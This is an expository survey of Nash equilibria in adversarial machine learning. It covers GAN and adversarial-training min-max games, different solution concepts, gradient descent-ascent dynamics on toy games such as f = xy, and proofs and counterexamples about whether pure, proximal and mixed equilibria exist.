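# Nash equilibria in adversarial machine learning: existence, stability and attraction

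## The game, its equilibria and the training dynamics

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one for each player in a game, at which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The concept comes from game theory, and machine learning applies it to methods that train two models against each other. The best known is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images and other data. Another is adversarial training, which makes a classifier more resistant to inputs that an attacker has altered. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) lists recent work on large language models as a further use of the same mathematics.

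Ordinary training has a single loss, and gradient descent with small enough steps lowers it until it levels off. Two opposed players have no shared loss to lower. A step that helps one hurts the other, so it is not obvious whether training will settle, or where.

### The min-max problem and two instances of it

The general problem is

min over x in X, max over y in Y, of f(x, y).

One player picks x to lower f(x, y), and the other picks y to raise it. The game is zero-sum because whatever one player gains, the other loses. In machine learning, x and y are usually long lists of numbers, such as the weights of two neural networks. The classical theory covers the convex-concave case, where f is convex in x for every fixed y and concave in y for every fixed x. When the players are neural networks, f is almost never convex-concave.

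Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN in 2014. Its generator G is a network that turns random noise z into a synthetic sample G(z). Its discriminator D is a second network that takes a sample s and outputs a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that s came from the real data. The two play

min over G, max over D, of V = E[log D(s)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

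where E denotes an average, the first over real samples and the second over noise. V is high when the discriminator gives real samples values near 1 and synthetic ones values near 0.

If G and D could be any functions, the generator would do best by reproducing the data exactly, and the discriminator would then output ½ everywhere. To see why, let p_data be the density of the real data and p_g the density of the generator's output. At each point s the discriminator's contribution to V is p_data log D + p_g log(1 − D), which is largest at D = p_data/(p_data + p_g). Substituting this best response into V gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p_data and p_g, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two densities agree. Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that p_g converges to p_data, provided the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and small updates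 act on p_g itself. The proof relies on V being convex in p_g.

In practice, training changes the generator's weights, and V is not convex in those weights, so in the paper's words, "the proofs do not apply". A survey by Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the ideal analysis also fails for finite models and finite samples, and some GANs have no pure Nash equilibrium.

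The game practitioners play also differs from the textbook one. Early in training, the discriminator easily rejects the generator's output, so log(1 − D(G(z))) goes flat and the generator receives almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead, which they state keeps the same fixed point and gives much stronger gradients early on. But the two payoffs no longer sum to zero, and as the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs points out, a single value function cannot describe the resulting game. Theorems about zero-sum games therefore apply to the original objective, and extending them to this "non-saturating" variant requires a separate argument.

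Adversarial training starts from a different worry. Changes to an image too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier get it wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, s + δ, c) ],

where θ holds the classifier's weights, s is an input with correct label c, L is the loss, and S is the set of perturbations δ open to the attacker. A common choice of S lets every pixel change by at most a fixed small amount. The inner maximisation is the problem of attacking a given classifier, and the outer minimisation is the problem of training a robust one. The attacker may choose a different δ for each input, so the maximising player's y is the whole collection of perturbations. In practice the inner problem gets an approximate answer from projected gradient ascent: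 take a step that raises the loss, move back to the nearest allowed perturbation, repeat. The classifier then trains on the perturbed inputs.

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, observed that both games are sequential as written, with the generator or classifier chosen first and the discriminator or attack then fitted to it. The order does not affect the value of the game in the convex-concave case, but in general it does, which is why the literature has more than one definition of a solution.

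### What counts as a solution

A small pursuit game is a useful test case. A pursuer picks x and an evader picks y, both between −1 and 1. The pursuer tries to minimize the squared distance f = (x − y)², and the evader tries to maximize it.

A *pure Nash equilibrium* is a pair (x*, y*) with

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) for every allowed x and y.

Such a pair is also called a saddle point. The pursuit game has none, because the pursuer gains by moving closer whenever the two positions differ, and the evader gains by moving away when they coincide. Jin and colleagues give another example of a smooth game with no equilibrium, f = sin(x + y) on the whole plane. Both slopes would have to vanish at an equilibrium, but wherever they do, f curves the same way in x as in y, so the point cannot be a minimum for one player and a maximum for the other.

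Even where a pure equilibrium exists, confirming it means solving a global optimisation problem for each player, and Jin and colleagues note that finding one is NP-hard in general. A *local Nash equilibrium* has to satisfy the same inequalities only for x and y within some small distance of x* and y*. (Some papers, including *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020), call this a "local saddle point".) The pursuit game has no local Nash equilibrium either, because the improving moves there can be arbitrarily small.

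A *first-order Nash point* asks for less again: no small feasible move improves either player's payoff to first order. In symbols,

∇_x f(x*, y*)·(x − x*) ≥ 0 and ∇_y f(x*, y*)·(y − y*) ≤ 0 for every allowed x and y.

Away from the edges of X and Y, this means that both gradients are zero. At an edge, a player's gradient may be nonzero as long as it pushes out of the allowed set. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (2026) expresses the same condition as a residual, the distance a point moves when each player takes a gradient step and the result is projected back onto the allowed set. The residual is zero at a first-order Nash point. Every local Nash equilibrium satisfies this condition. *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods* (2019) adopted the notion as a "less ambitious goal" than a true equilibrium, and *STON'R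 Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* (2026) notes that every continuously differentiable game in its setting has at least one first-order Nash equilibrium. Papers also call such a point a "stationary point", "variational Nash equilibrium" or "min-max critical point".

First-order Nash points are guaranteed to exist, but the condition that defines them is very weak. For f = −x² + y², both gradients vanish at the origin, so the origin is a first-order Nash point. Yet each player is at its worst available point there and would gain by moving in any direction.

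In a *mixed Nash equilibrium*, each player chooses a probability distribution over its options, the payoff is the expected value of f, and neither player can gain by switching to another distribution. Glicksberg proved in 1952 that such an equilibrium exists whenever f is continuous and the players' sets are compact (closed and bounded), and the order of play then no longer matters. For networks, mixed equilibria are hard to work with in practice because a distribution over all possible weight settings is infinite-dimensional.

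The *local minimax point*, which Jin and colleagues proposed, takes the order of play seriously. Player x moves first and y replies. The pair (x*, y*) qualifies if there is a radius r(δ) that shrinks to zero with δ such that, for all small enough δ and all x and y within δ of x* and y*,

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ max of f(x, y′) over all y′ within r(δ) of y*.

The left-hand inequality makes y* a local best reply. The right-hand inequality differs from the Nash condition only in letting y readjust slightly when x deviates. Readjusting can only raise f, so deviating is less attractive to x and more points qualify. Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point, though a game may have neither. At a global minimax point, y* is a global best reply to x*, and x* minimises the worst case over all replies. Such a point always exists when f is continuous and the sets are compact, but it need not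 be stationary.

The pursuit game separates nearly all of these notions:

| Notion | Where the pursuit game has one |
|---|---|
| Pure Nash equilibrium | nowhere |
| Local Nash equilibrium | nowhere |
| First-order Nash point | every point with x = y |
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | x = 0; y = 1 or −1 with probability ½ each |
| Local minimax point | nowhere |
| Global minimax point | (0, 1) and (0, −1) |

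The pursuer's sensible strategy is to stand in the middle while the evader chooses between the two ends with equal probability. At the first-order points, the pursuer has caught the evader, so the evader's position is a poor choice.

### Second-derivative tests

At a point where f is smooth and both gradients are zero, the second derivatives usually determine what kind of point it is. The point is a *strict local Nash equilibrium* if f_xx, the matrix of second derivatives in x, is positive definite and f_yy, the matrix of second derivatives in y, is negative definite. This means that f curves upwards in every x direction and downwards in every y direction. The condition does not involve the matrices of mixed derivatives, f_xy and f_yx.

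For a *strict local minimax point* f_yy must again be negative definite, but the condition on x becomes

f_xx − f_xy f_yy⁻¹ f_yx positive definite.

If x shifts by a small dx, y's best reply shifts by dy = −f_yy⁻¹ f_yx dx, because that keeps the slope in y at zero. Substituting this reply into f gives the expression above as the curvature in x. The second term never reduces this curvature, since −f_yy⁻¹ is positive definite, so strong enough interaction between the players can outweigh a negative f_xx.

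Jin and colleagues illustrate this with f = −x² + 5xy − y² at the origin. With y held at 0, the function is −x², so the minimising player gains by moving either way and the origin is not a local Nash equilibrium. But if the maximising player can respond to x, the best response is y = 5x/2, and f becomes 5.25x², which is lowest at x = 0. The origin also passes the second-derivative test for a strict local minimax point, since f_xx = −2, f_yy = −2 and f_xy = 5 give f_xx − f_xy²/f_yy = −2 + 25/2 = 10.5, which is positive.

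The right equilibrium notion depends on the application. An attacker who sees the finished classifier can respond to it, so a change that helps against one fixed attack may not be a real improvement. This favours the minimax notion for adversarial training.

### Gradient descent-ascent

The standard training rule is gradient descent-ascent, or GDA. With step size h for x, the *simultaneous* version computes both updates from the current pair:

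x_new = x − h ∇_x f(x, y)

y_new = y + τh ∇_y f(x, y)

The *alternating* version updates x first and uses x_new in the second line. When X or Y has a boundary, each step ends with a projection back onto the allowed set. τ is the *timescale ratio*, the learning rate of the maximising player divided by that of the minimising player. When steps are small, using a ratio of τ is much like taking τ ascent steps for every descent step. The value of τ affects which points attract training.

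GAN training has used both simultaneous and alternating updates. The 2014 GAN algorithm takes k discriminator steps for each generator step, with k = 1 in the experiments. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* recommends simultaneous updates, with one step for each player. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021), however, reports that GAN practitioners widely use alternating updates.

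As the steps become infinitely small, both versions approach the same continuous motion, the *GDA flow*:

dx/dt = −∇_x f(x, y), dy/dt = τ ∇_y f(x, y).

The flow is easier to analyse than the discrete rules, and theorists often study it first. It can mislead, as the next example shows.

### The game f = xy

Let x and y be real numbers and f = xy. This is about the simplest game in which the players interact. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* that a Wasserstein GAN, a GAN variant with a different objective, reduces to a game of this bilinear type when the generator and discriminator are both linear.

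The origin is the only pure Nash equilibrium. If x = 0, the maximising player gets 0 whatever it does, and if y = 0 the same is true of the minimising player. At any other point at least one player can improve. The equilibrium is not strict, because f_xx and f_yy are both zero.

With τ = 1, the flow is dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x. The squared distance from the origin is constant because its rate of change is 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0. Every trajectory is therefore a circle around the equilibrium, completed in time 2π. For other values of τ, the trajectories are ellipses along which τx² + y² is constant, so the players still do not converge to the equilibrium.

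A simultaneous step of size h gives x_new = x − hy and y_new = y + hx. Squaring and adding, the cross terms cancel:

x_new² + y_new² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²).

Each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + h²). With h = 0.1, the distance grows by about 37 per cent per turn, which takes about 63 steps, and doubles roughly every 140 steps. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but do not reverse it, because the factor exceeds 1 for every positive h. Geometrically, each step follows the tangent of a circle centred on the equilibrium, so it always lands outside that circle.

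If the players instead update alternately, y_new = y + h(x − hy), and x² − hxy + y² stays constant. For h below 2, this confines the iterates to an ellipse, so they neither converge to the origin nor diverge. At h = 0.1, their distance from the origin varies by only about 5 per cent. In *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) credit Bailey and colleagues with finding a conserved "energy" of this kind for bilinear games in general in 2020.

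Two remedies do reach the origin, which shows that the training rule caused the failure. One is to average the iterates. Gidel and colleagues proved that the running average of alternating GDA converges to the equilibrium, while that of simultaneous GDA diverges. The other is extrapolation, or the extragradient method, in which each player computes its gradient at a look-ahead point and applies it from the current one. This multiplies the squared distance by 1 − h² + h⁴, so at h = 0.1 the distance halves about every 140 steps.

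Averaging has a theory of its own, stated in terms of the *duality gap*. This is the sum of what the two players could gain by switching to best responses,

gap(x, y) = max over y′ of f(x, y′) − min over x′ of f(x′, y),

and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. For f = xy with both players confined to [−1, 1] it equals |x| + |y|. Nan and colleagues showed that in matrix games (f bilinear, each player choosing a probability vector) with an equilibrium that gives every option positive weight, the gap of the averaged iterates of alternating GDA shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps. Their numerical worst-case analysis suggests that simultaneous GDA manages only 1/√T. These guarantees lean on the convex-concave shape of the game. Nothing comparable holds for the average of two settings of a neural network's weights, which may be a much worse network than either.

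### Existence, stability and attraction

Whether an equilibrium exists and whether it is stable are separate questions. The pursuit game has no pure equilibrium. A fixed point is *asymptotically stable* if trajectories that start close to it stay close and converge to it. The origin of f = xy is not asymptotically stable under any of the plain gradient rules. Nearby trajectories stay close without converging under the flow and alternating GDA, and they leave under simultaneous GDA. The usual way to check stability is to linearise the dynamics at the point and compute the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. For the flow, the point is asymptotically stable if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts. For f = xy with τ = 1, the eigenvalues are i and −i, whose real parts are zero.

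Even if an equilibrium is stable, training may not reach it from far away. Take f = (x² − 1)² + x/4 − y², in which the players do not interact. The game has an asymptotically stable pure Nash equilibrium near x = −1.03, y = 0. But the flow from any start to the right of x ≈ 0.06 settles near x = 0.97, at a local Nash equilibrium that is not a global one. When the players do interact, the competing *attractor*, a set that draws in every trajectory starting near it, can be a closed cycle instead of a point.

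Convergence also does not prove that training has found an equilibrium. If the pursuit game starts with x a little below y and the flow runs with τ = 1, both players move right at the same speed until the evader reaches the boundary at 1, and the pursuer then closes in. The motion converges to (1, 1), which is a first-order Nash point but not a Nash equilibrium, since the evader has its lowest possible payoff there.

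Evidence on these questions comes from theorems, solvable models and experiments. A theorem covers every game that meets its assumptions, so its practical value depends on whether real networks meet them. The 2014 convergence proof for GANs is correct, but it describes a procedure that nobody uses in practice. A solvable model such as f = xy can refute a general claim and show why a failure happens, but not how often it happens in networks with millions of weights. Experiments examine those networks directly, but they cannot easily verify an equilibrium. Showing that a trained pair is a Nash equilibrium requires each player's best response over all its possible weights. A search yields only the best response it found, so an estimated duality gap is a lower bound on the true one. Mądry and colleagues met the same limit in 2017, when they ran their attack from 100,000 random starting points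 around individual test images. The resulting losses clustered tightly, which is good evidence that gradient methods had little more to find, but they acknowledged that an isolated and much stronger attack could still exist.

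## When a GAN has a pure Nash equilibrium: proofs and counterexamples

A convex-concave game on compact convex sets always has a pure Nash equilibrium. Peng, Chen and Johansson (2025), in *A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex–Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, attribute this theorem to Fan (1953) and note that existence is no longer guaranteed without convexity. The theorem therefore does not apply to nearly all GANs built from neural networks. Whether such a GAN has a pure equilibrium depends mainly on which distributions the generator can produce and which discriminators it plays against.

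### When the generator can match the data

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the first positive result in 2014. As shown earlier, a generator that moves first does best by matching the data exactly, which holds V to −log 4. A Nash equilibrium also requires that the generator gain nothing by changing its distribution while the discriminator stays fixed. It gains nothing here because the best discriminator outputs ½ for every sample, so V is log ½ + log ½ = −log 4 whatever the generator does.

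Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, prove a general version. A GAN is *realizable* if its generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly. In that case the matching generator G* and a suitable constant discriminator D_c form a pure Nash equilibrium:

V(G*, D) ≤ V(G*, D_c) ≤ V(G, D_c) for every G and D.

The result covers the original GAN and three variants. An f-GAN replaces the Jensen–Shannon divergence with another divergence, defined by a convex function f. A Wasserstein GAN minimises the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Its discriminator can output any real number but must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning its output never changes faster than its input. The second-order Wasserstein GAN uses the square of the distance travelled instead.

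The proof is short for the Wasserstein GAN, where V = E[D(real)] − E[D(generated)]. If the generated distribution matches the real one, the two averages are equal for every D, so V = 0 and no discriminator does better than a constant one. V is also 0 for every generator when the discriminator is constant, so neither player can gain by deviating. The argument for f-GANs is similar, with a discriminator that always outputs f′(1).

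This proof doesn't depend on convexity or on the architecture, so it also holds for neural networks, as long as the generator can match the data and the discriminator can output a constant. A network can do the latter by setting its last layer's weights to zero. The equilibrium is only weak for the generator, since every other generator does equally well against the constant discriminator D_c. *UCD* (2025), which modifies the discriminator of image-generating GANs, still targets the ideal case where the generated and real distributions agree, and starts from the equalities that hold there.

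The constant discriminator matters as much as the matching generator. Majumdar (2025), in *Dictionary—Transform Generative Adversarial Networks*, proposed a GAN whose players are both matrices and offered a proof that it always has a Nash equilibrium. The generator multiplies a sparse random vector by a matrix A of limited size. The discriminator applies a matrix T, whose rows must have length 1, and the objective is the average size of Ts over real samples s minus its average size over generated ones. The proof treats this objective as convex in A, but it is concave because the generated term is subtracted. The proof also requires the set of allowed matrices T to be convex, but the row-length constraint makes it non-convex.

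A small example shows that the theorem is false as stated. Suppose the data have two coordinates and equal variance in every direction, size means squared length, and T has a single row t. The discriminator then tries to find a direction t in which real data vary more than generated data. For any fixed t, the generator does best by putting all its variance along t. But the discriminator then does best by rotating t by 90 degrees, to a direction in which the generated data do not vary at all. One player can therefore always improve by changing its choice, so the game has no pure equilibrium, even if the limit on A is loose enough for the generator to match the data. Requiring rows of length 1 rules out T = 0, the constant discriminator that would have made an equilibrium possible.

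### Why real GANs fall outside the theorem

In practice V averages over a finite training set, so the generator has to match the distribution that puts equal weight on each training example. Farnia and Ozdaglar point out that a generator that did this would only have memorised the training set. A continuous network fed with Gaussian noise cannot do it exactly, because its possible outputs form one connected set and the training examples are isolated points. Regularisation, such as spectral normalisation, which limits how far each layer can stretch its input, moves the generator further from realizability. In Farnia and Ozdaglar's experiments with regularised GANs, the estimated divergence never reached zero.

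Finite samples can remove the equilibrium even when the generator's family contains the true distribution. Zhang (2022), in *On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes*, studied data that consist of sequences of d numbers whose statistics are the same at every position. The generator passes white noise Z through an adjustable filter α, and the real data X come from a filter of the same kind. The discriminator chooses a direction β of length at most 1 and compares the average squared projections of real and generated sequences onto it:

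V_n(α, β) = ( E_n[⟨β, X⟩²] − E_n[⟨β, α ⋆ Z⟩²] )².

Here E_n is an average over n samples and ⋆ is circular convolution, the operation that applies the filter.

The best β gives the direction in which the sample covariances of real and generated data differ most. Because the data and the noise are independent draws, the two covariances differ for every filter α with probability 1, under mild conditions (at least two samples, an even d and no frequency missing from the true process). V_n is therefore positive at the best β. For any fixed β, however, the generator has only one number to match, and some α matches it, which brings V_n to zero. An equilibrium would require V_n to be both positive and zero, so almost surely none exists.

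To measure how far this moves the generator, Zhang started it at the true filter with d = 4, computed the best β, and let the generator adapt to that β. The error in the generator's covariance rose from zero to an average of 2.11 with 10 samples, 0.18 with 1,000 and 0.018 with 100,000. This error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples.

An equilibrium exists again if the discriminator instead compares the total energy of filtered sequences, ‖X ⋆ β‖², which does not depend on position. This total depends only on how much energy the data have at each frequency, which the generator can match exactly on the sample. V_n is then zero for every β, so this generator forms an equilibrium with any β, and its covariance approaches the true one as n grows. Unlike the first discriminator, this one cannot detect the sampling noise that no generator of this kind can reproduce.

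Zhang also describes an intermediate case with complex-valued directions, where the game has first-order Nash points whose generators approach the truth as n grows. Although these points are good solutions, they are almost surely not Nash equilibria, because the discriminator can still improve its payoff to second order.

### Gaussian data and a generator with a cap

Farnia and Ozdaglar prove non-existence in a setting without sampling error. The data follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance σ²I, where σ > 1. The generator is linear, G(z) = Wz + u, with standard normal noise z. The matrix W must have spectral norm at most 1, which means that it cannot stretch any vector, but the shift u is free. The generator's output is therefore always narrower than the data. The theorem makes a separate claim for each kind of GAN:

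| Game | Discriminators allowed | Further assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-GAN | any function | noise and data have the same dimension; t²f″(t) never decreases for t > 0 | no pure Nash equilibrium |
| Wasserstein GAN | 1-Lipschitz functions | noise and data are one-dimensional | no pure Nash equilibrium |
| Second-order Wasserstein GAN | all functions admissible for the squared-distance cost | none | no pure Nash equilibrium |
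| Second-order Wasserstein GAN | quadratic functions | none | no local Nash equilibrium |

The condition on f holds for the original GAN, where t²f″(t) = t/(t + 1).

The one-dimensional Wasserstein GAN with σ = 2 is easy to work through. The data X follow N(0, 4), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4. The generator produces wZ + u with |w| ≤ 1, and the objective is

V = E[D(X)] − E[D(wZ + u)].

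In one dimension, an optimal transport plan pairs each quantile of one distribution with the same quantile of the other. The Wasserstein distance is therefore the average of |(2 − |w|)Z − u|, which is smallest at |w| = 1 and u = 0. So the best generator has weight 1 and outputs its noise unchanged, giving a distance of E|Z| = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80.

Against this generator, the best discriminator is D(x) = |x|, unique up to an added constant. On average, real samples lie about 1.60 from zero and generated samples about 0.80, so V ≈ 0.80.

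With this discriminator fixed, the generator lowers V by producing samples further from zero. The cap on w stops the generator from widening its output, but it can still shift the output by changing u. At u = 3, the average distance of generated samples from zero is about 3.00, and V falls to 1.60 − 3.00 = −1.40. Larger shifts lower V without limit. Small shifts also lower V, by about 0.40u², so the pair is not even a local Nash equilibrium. If the discriminator then responds optimally to u = 3, V rises to 3.00.

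No other pair can be an equilibrium either. In any zero-sum game, the minimising player's equilibrium strategies also minimise that player's worst-case loss. An equilibrium generator would therefore have to be the distance-minimising one, which we have already ruled out.

The general proof is similar. When the data are more spread out than the generator's output, the generator's objective subtracts the average of a function that is convex in the generated sample, at least in some direction. For the Wasserstein GAN this function is the best discriminator itself, and for the other two games it is a transform of it. Subtracting this average makes the objective curve downwards as u varies, so it has no minimum. In the original GAN, with σ = 2 and the generator at N(0, 1), the best discriminator gives a sample at 0 a one-in-three chance of being real and a sample at 3 a chance of about 94 per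 cent. Samples far from the centre are nearly always real, so the generator gains by moving its output there.

The one-dimensional example depends on the free shift u. If u must be 0, the generator's best choice against the discriminator |x| is |w| = 1, and this generator and discriminator form a Nash equilibrium even though the generator still cannot match the data. Restricting u to an interval around zero does not create this equilibrium, because even an arbitrarily small shift improves the generator's objective.

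### The opposite case, and the role of mixtures

The conclusion changes when the generator's output is too wide. Farnia and Ozdaglar show that both kinds of Wasserstein GAN have a Nash equilibrium if σ < 1 and every singular value of W is at least 1, so W never shrinks a vector. With σ = ½ in one dimension, the best generator again has w = 1 and u = 0, but the best discriminator is now −|x| and V ≈ 0.40. Shifting the output by 3 raises V to about 2.60, and increasing w also raises V, so the generator can't lower V by changing w or u.

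The asymmetry comes from how the discriminator scores samples. If the generated samples are too concentrated, it gives higher scores to samples farther from the centre, so the generator can easily raise its score by shifting its distribution, without resembling the data any better. If the generated samples are too spread out, the discriminator gives higher scores to samples closer to the centre. The generator then scores highest by staying centred and as narrow as its limits allow, which also brings it closest to the data.

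Neither generator can match the data, so non-realizability alone does not explain the missing equilibrium. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2021) prove in *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* that a GAN with a finite set of possible data points and an unrestricted discriminator has an equilibrium if the distributions its generator can produce form a compact convex set, even if the data distribution lies outside that set. At this equilibrium, the generator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the discriminator plays its best reply. The proof works with distributions instead of weights because V is linear in p_g and concave in D, which allows a minimax theorem to be applied. They prove the same for f-GANs when f is strictly convex and the divergence stays finite.

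Convexity here means that if the generator can produce two distributions, it can also produce any mixture of them. The linear Gaussian generator lacks this property, because an equal mixture of N(3, 1) and N(−3, 1) has two peaks and so is not Gaussian.

The linearity of V in p_g also gives a simple test for non-existence. Suppose (G*, D*) is an equilibrium, and consider a mixture that samples at random from several generators. Against D*, the mixture's V is the average of its components' values, none of which is below V(G*, D*). Its V against its own best discriminator is at least as high. So if some mixture gets closer to the data than the best single generator, measured by V against each one's best discriminator, the GAN has no pure equilibrium.

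The two Gaussian examples give opposite results on this test. For σ = 2, keeping w = 1 and drawing u from N(0, 3) reproduces the data exactly, so mixing reduces the distance from 0.80 to zero. For σ = ½, mixing wide distributions never produces a narrower one, so the equilibrium remains. Randomised players regain an equilibrium by using such mixtures. The test also applies to neural generators when V averages over all possible noise, but it does not show how often a mixture beats the best single network.

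### The proximal equilibrium

Farnia and Ozdaglar respond to their counterexample with a weaker solution concept. Because the generator moves first, they argue, the discriminator should have some room to react when the generator deviates. They replace V with

V_λ(G, D) = max over D̃ of [ V(G, D̃) − (λ/2)‖D̃ − D‖² ],

where ‖D̃ − D‖² measures how far the discriminator moves from D to D̃. A pair is a *λ-proximal equilibrium* if it is a Nash equilibrium of V_λ. In terms of the original objective, this means that for every G and D

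V(G*, D) ≤ V(G*, D*) ≤ max over D̃ of [ V(G, D̃) − (λ/2)‖D̃ − D*‖² ].

The left-hand inequality is the usual Nash condition for the discriminator. The right-hand inequality lets the discriminator adjust when the generator deviates, subject to a penalty set by λ. With λ = 0 there is no penalty, and the definition gives the global minimax points. As λ tends to infinity, the discriminator becomes unable to move, and the definition approaches the Nash equilibrium. Every equilibrium for a given λ is also an equilibrium for any smaller λ. The local minimax point has a similar motivation, but it restricts the discriminator's response to a small neighbourhood instead of penalizing it, and it considers only small deviations.

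For Wasserstein GANs, the discriminator's movement is the average squared change in its slope over the real data. The theorem for the second-order version uses a transport cost of η/2 times the squared distance. By this theorem, the generator that minimises this cost and its best discriminator form a proximal equilibrium with λ = 1/η, provided that the best discriminators against all possible generators form a convex set.

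The Gaussian example with σ = 2 and η = 1 shows how this works. The best generator is N(0, 1), the best discriminator is x²/4, and the objective is ½. If the discriminator cannot move, a shift u lowers the objective to ½ − u²/2. If it can reply freely, the same shift raises the objective to ½ + u²/2. Under the proximal rule it can reply with x²/4 − bx for a charge of λb²/2. The best choice of b brings the penalised objective to

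½ − u²/2 + u²/(1 + λ/2),

which is at least ½ whenever λ ≤ 2. The generator then has nothing to gain from shifting.

The result for the ordinary Wasserstein GAN is more restrictive. It requires a convexity condition and an optimal transport map that moves every data point by at least η/2, and it then gives a proximal equilibrium with λ = η. The worked example with discriminator |x| fails the second condition for every positive η, because its transport map takes each point x to x/2 and so barely moves points near zero.

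This game also has no proximal equilibrium for any λ > 0 under this measure of movement. A small shift u lowers V by about 0.40u² if the discriminator stays fixed. To recover the loss, the discriminator would have to change its slope near zero, and for any fixed λ > 0 the best such change recovers only an amount proportional to u³, so small enough shifts still lower V. Some GANs without a Nash equilibrium therefore have a proximal equilibrium, but not all do.

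The definition of a proximal equilibrium also led to a training method, in which the discriminator takes several steps on the penalised objective before each generator step. In 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the method improved the Inception score, a measure of image quality and variety, in all four configurations tested. Higher scores do not establish that training had reached a proximal equilibrium.

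### Points that always exist

First-order Nash points exist whenever f is continuously differentiable and the players' sets X and Y are compact and convex. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, derive existence from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous map from a compact convex set to itself leaves at least one point in place. The map to use is a single step of projected gradient descent-ascent,

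M(x, y) = ( P_X[x − ∇_x f(x, y)], P_Y[y + ∇_y f(x, y)] ),

where P_X and P_Y send a point to the nearest point of X or Y.

This map satisfies Brouwer's conditions. The projections keep its output inside the allowed set. The map is continuous because the gradients are continuous by assumption and projection onto a closed convex set never moves two points further apart. Some pair (x*, y*) therefore satisfies M(x*, y*) = (x*, y*).

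It remains to check that this pair is a first-order Nash point. If x* is the nearest point of X to x* − ∇_x f(x*, y*), then the step −∇_x f(x*, y*) makes no acute angle with any direction that leads from x* into X. This gives

∇_x f(x*, y*)·(x − x*) ≥ 0 for every x in X,

which is the first-order condition for the minimising player. The same argument with the sign reversed gives the condition for y.

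In an *antisymmetric* game, exchanging the players' choices reverses the sign of f. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) uses Brouwer's theorem to prove that if f is smooth and both players choose from the same compact convex set, such a game has a first-order Nash point at which they make the same choice.

The result can fail when the variables are unbounded. For example, f = x + y has no first-order Nash point on the whole plane, because its gradient is never zero. Network weights are usually unbounded, although the original Wasserstein GAN clips its discriminator's weights to a box. Networks with kinked activation functions such as ReLU also lack the continuous gradients that the proof uses.

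Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only a first-order Nash point, which is much weaker than an equilibrium and can be bad for a player, as in the pursuit game. In the Gaussian example for the second-order Wasserstein GAN, the generator N(0, 1) with discriminator x²/4 is such a point, because the slope in u is zero and the cap blocks any increase in w. Every shift still benefits the generator, and the proof doesn't rule this out because it uses only slopes, not curvature.

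Daskalakis and colleagues call a pair of strategies an (ε, δ)-local equilibrium if neither player can gain ε or more by moving a distance of at most δ. When the gradient of f changes at a rate of at most L, such pairs always exist for δ < √(2ε/L). Within that radius, curvature can change f by at most Lδ²/2, which is less than ε, so any point where neither player has a first-order gain qualifies. Existence is no longer guaranteed when δ is comparable to the size of the whole feasible set.

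A global minimax point exists whenever f is continuous and the players' sets are compact, even if the sets are not convex. The worst case, max over y of f(x, y), is then a continuous function of x, so it attains its minimum at some x*, and some y* attains the maximum against x*. Peng and colleagues accordingly use approximate first-order points in their 2025 analysis when the players' sets are convex and global minimax points when they are not. In a GAN, the global minimax solution is the generator with the smallest divergence from the data, together with its best discriminator. In the worked Wasserstein example, this is N(0, 1) with |x|, and the generator moves away from N(0, 1) if the discriminator is held fixed at |x|.

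## Equilibria of randomised players: mixtures of generators and randomised classifiers

In the Gaussian example where the generator's output is too narrow, no single generator belongs to an equilibrium, but a random mixture of generators reproduces the data exactly. Many other games that lack an equilibrium also have one when the players may randomise. The drawback is that each player is then a probability distribution over networks instead of one network, and much of the work on these equilibria is about making that distribution small enough to use.

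### Why randomising restores an equilibrium

If the players draw x and y independently from distributions P and Q, the payoff is the average

F(P, Q) = E[f(x, y)].

When X and Y are compact and f is continuous, Glicksberg's theorem provides distributions P* and Q* with

F(P*, Q) ≤ F(P*, Q*) ≤ F(P, Q*) for every P and Q.

The theorem needs no condition on the shape of f because F is linear in each distribution, so the expected payoff of a coin flip between two strategies is the average of their separate payoffs. Any mixture of two best replies is therefore also a best reply. A point between two pure best replies, however, need not be one. In the pursuit game, if the pursuer stands at 0, the evader's best replies are −1 and 1, but the point halfway between them is the worst reply. A coin flip between −1 and 1 is as good as either end. The pursuer's expected loss against that coin flip is x²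 + 1, which is lowest at x = 0, so neither player gains by changing strategy.

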